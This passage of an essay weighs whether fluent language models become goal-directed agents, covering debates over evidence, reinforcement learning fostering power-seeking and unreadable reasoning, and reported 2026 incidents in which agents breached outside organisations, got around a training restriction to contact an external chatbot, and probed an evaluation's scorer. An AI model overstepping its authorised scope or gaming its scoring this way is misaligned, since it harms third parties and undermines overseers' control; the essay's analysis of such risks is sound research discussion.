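His opponent replied that he had always expected AI to look fine until it became powerful enough to be dangerous, so the good behaviour of present models told him little. Whether this reply works depends on what the theory predicted. If *A* is the package-deal view, *B* is Turner's and *E* is the evidence of docile models, then

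$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of models as capable and docile as GPT-4 was 90% on Turner's view and 30% on the package-deal view. The existence of such models should then triple the odds in favour of Turner's view. If the chance was also 90% on the package-deal view, the odds should not change.

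Nobody wrote such numbers down in advance. Writing from before 2018 suggests that many risk writers had no particular expectation about this period, and Yudkowsky has said he thought too little about it. A theory that made no prediction should lose some credibility relative to one that predicted correctly, but less than a theory that predicted the opposite. One participant compared judging the theory by today's models to judging someone's theory of Go by a move in chess. That is a reasonable defence if the theory is only about machines far more capable than today's, but then its supporters cannot also count today's misbehaving agents as confirmation.

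An essay on LessWrong took the defence further, arguing that present AI systems provide almost no data about AGI. Its author thought the word "AI" misleads people into treating the two as the same kind of thing, and compared this to studying the computer opponents in old shooting games to learn about language models. The author thought we should reason instead from human beings, who are the only powerful general intelligences we know and who do plan and pursue goals.

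Turner answered that people also mostly care about one another and have not destroyed the world, so the same comparison could support the opposite conclusion. Another reader pointed out that useful machines might have had to be as wilful as chimpanzees, which need treats before they will do a task, whereas language models summarise novels without such rewards. This seems to be evidence that usefulness does not require wilfulness, at least up to the level of current models. The essay's author conceded that the title might have been too strong but mostly stood by it.

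Whatever happens with AGI, the essay cannot rescue the agency claim. The claim is about fluent machines, and people can examine those directly.

### Byrnes on a different kind of system

Steven Byrnes thinks that language models will never be very dangerous but is still very worried about AI, a position he sets out in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects AI systems of a different design to eventually transform the world. He complains that critics argue that a language model will never be a powerful agent, and then treat this as a refutation of all worry about AI.

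In a June 2026 update, Byrnes stood by the argument but regretted the word "plateau". He notes that chess programs get better every year and nobody expects one to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things but always be bad at others that matter for transforming the world.

He gives a reason in the comments but doesn't argue for it at length, because he does not want to help anyone build such a system. He came to believe that a machine needs reinforcement learning throughout its development, as brains do, to reach dangerous levels of ability. He did not count training on people's ratings, which he regarded as a finishing touch. He thought it was not yet clear whether he was right.

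This position sharply separates language from agency, since it holds that fluency is not even a step toward the dangerous kind of agent. But developments since 2023 complicate it. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning than the finishing touch he had in mind, and the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. His view could still be correct if the remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgement about open-ended work, turn out to be permanent. He did not say in the post which weaknesses he expects to last.

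### Reinforcement learning and the old worries

*Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Two of them stressed that a language model by itself was not very frightening, because it had no long-term goals. But seven of the 17 expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with additions such as software to make it act as an agent. If both opinions are right, there is reason to worry about what the additions do.

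After OpenAI introduced its reasoning models o1 and o3, another forum writer argued that open-ended reinforcement learning was the addition to fear. The argument has three steps:

1. Rewarding a model for solving hard problems rewards any sequence of steps that leads to a solution, including planning ahead.
2. Some plans, such as gaining access to more resources or avoiding interruption, help with nearly any goal.
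3. So enough of this training may produce the strategic agents that earlier writers described, even though the model began as a harmless predictor.

The writer saw much less danger in building elaborate software around a model trained mainly to predict text, but also feared that rewarding a model only for its final answers would do nothing to keep its written reasoning honest, which would make its planning hard to detect.

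A machine-learning researcher disagreed about the remedy, arguing that companies will reach any given level of ability by one method or another, and that a weaker model that reasons in readable text is easier to monitor than a stronger one that does all its reasoning internally. The two agreed that reinforcement learning makes models more capable and more like agents, but disagreed about whether people could keep the reasoning readable and truthful, and whether anyone should accept the extra ability as inevitable.

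The before-and-after studies support the first step, since agents planned, checked their work and kept to a goal better after training. The studies do not test the second step, because the agents worked in small environments where more power would not have helped them. Accepting the argument also means giving up the agency claim, because the danger would come from training that happens after a model is already fluent.

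### Agents outside their authorised scope

In 2026 developers reported several cases in which language-model agents did things that nobody had authorised. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had likely broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got around a restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, and the company paused much of the work on its most capable models.

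These agents were certainly pursuing outcomes over many steps, in ways their developers had not wanted. The view that every language model is a passive text generator does not fit the systems now in use.

It is harder to say whose goals the agents were pursuing. In the evaluations, people had given them a target, and an agent that attacks a real company during an exercise may have pursued its assigned goal past the limits of the exercise. That is dangerous, but it doesn't require the agent to have a goal of its own.

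The Hugging Face case may go a little further. METR investigated it independently and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which no user had asked them to do. This aim may have come from reinforcement learning, since a system trained to earn scores might be expected to take an interest in scorers. Kokotajlo raised this possibility in the dispute with Barnett, arguing that a trained system might aim for high marks rather than for what the marks measure. But an investigator reading an agent's messages can misjudge its motives, and a single evaluation cannot show whether the aim would persist in work that nobody scores.

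The cases provide little support for the claim that fluency brings goals with it. All of them involved agents with tools, at companies that train their models heavily to complete tasks. Plain chatbots have no such record, but that is also weak evidence, because a chatbot without tools could not have broken into anything, whatever its goals. A better test would be to give a base model and the finished agent the same tools and loop, and compare how often each went beyond its instructions.
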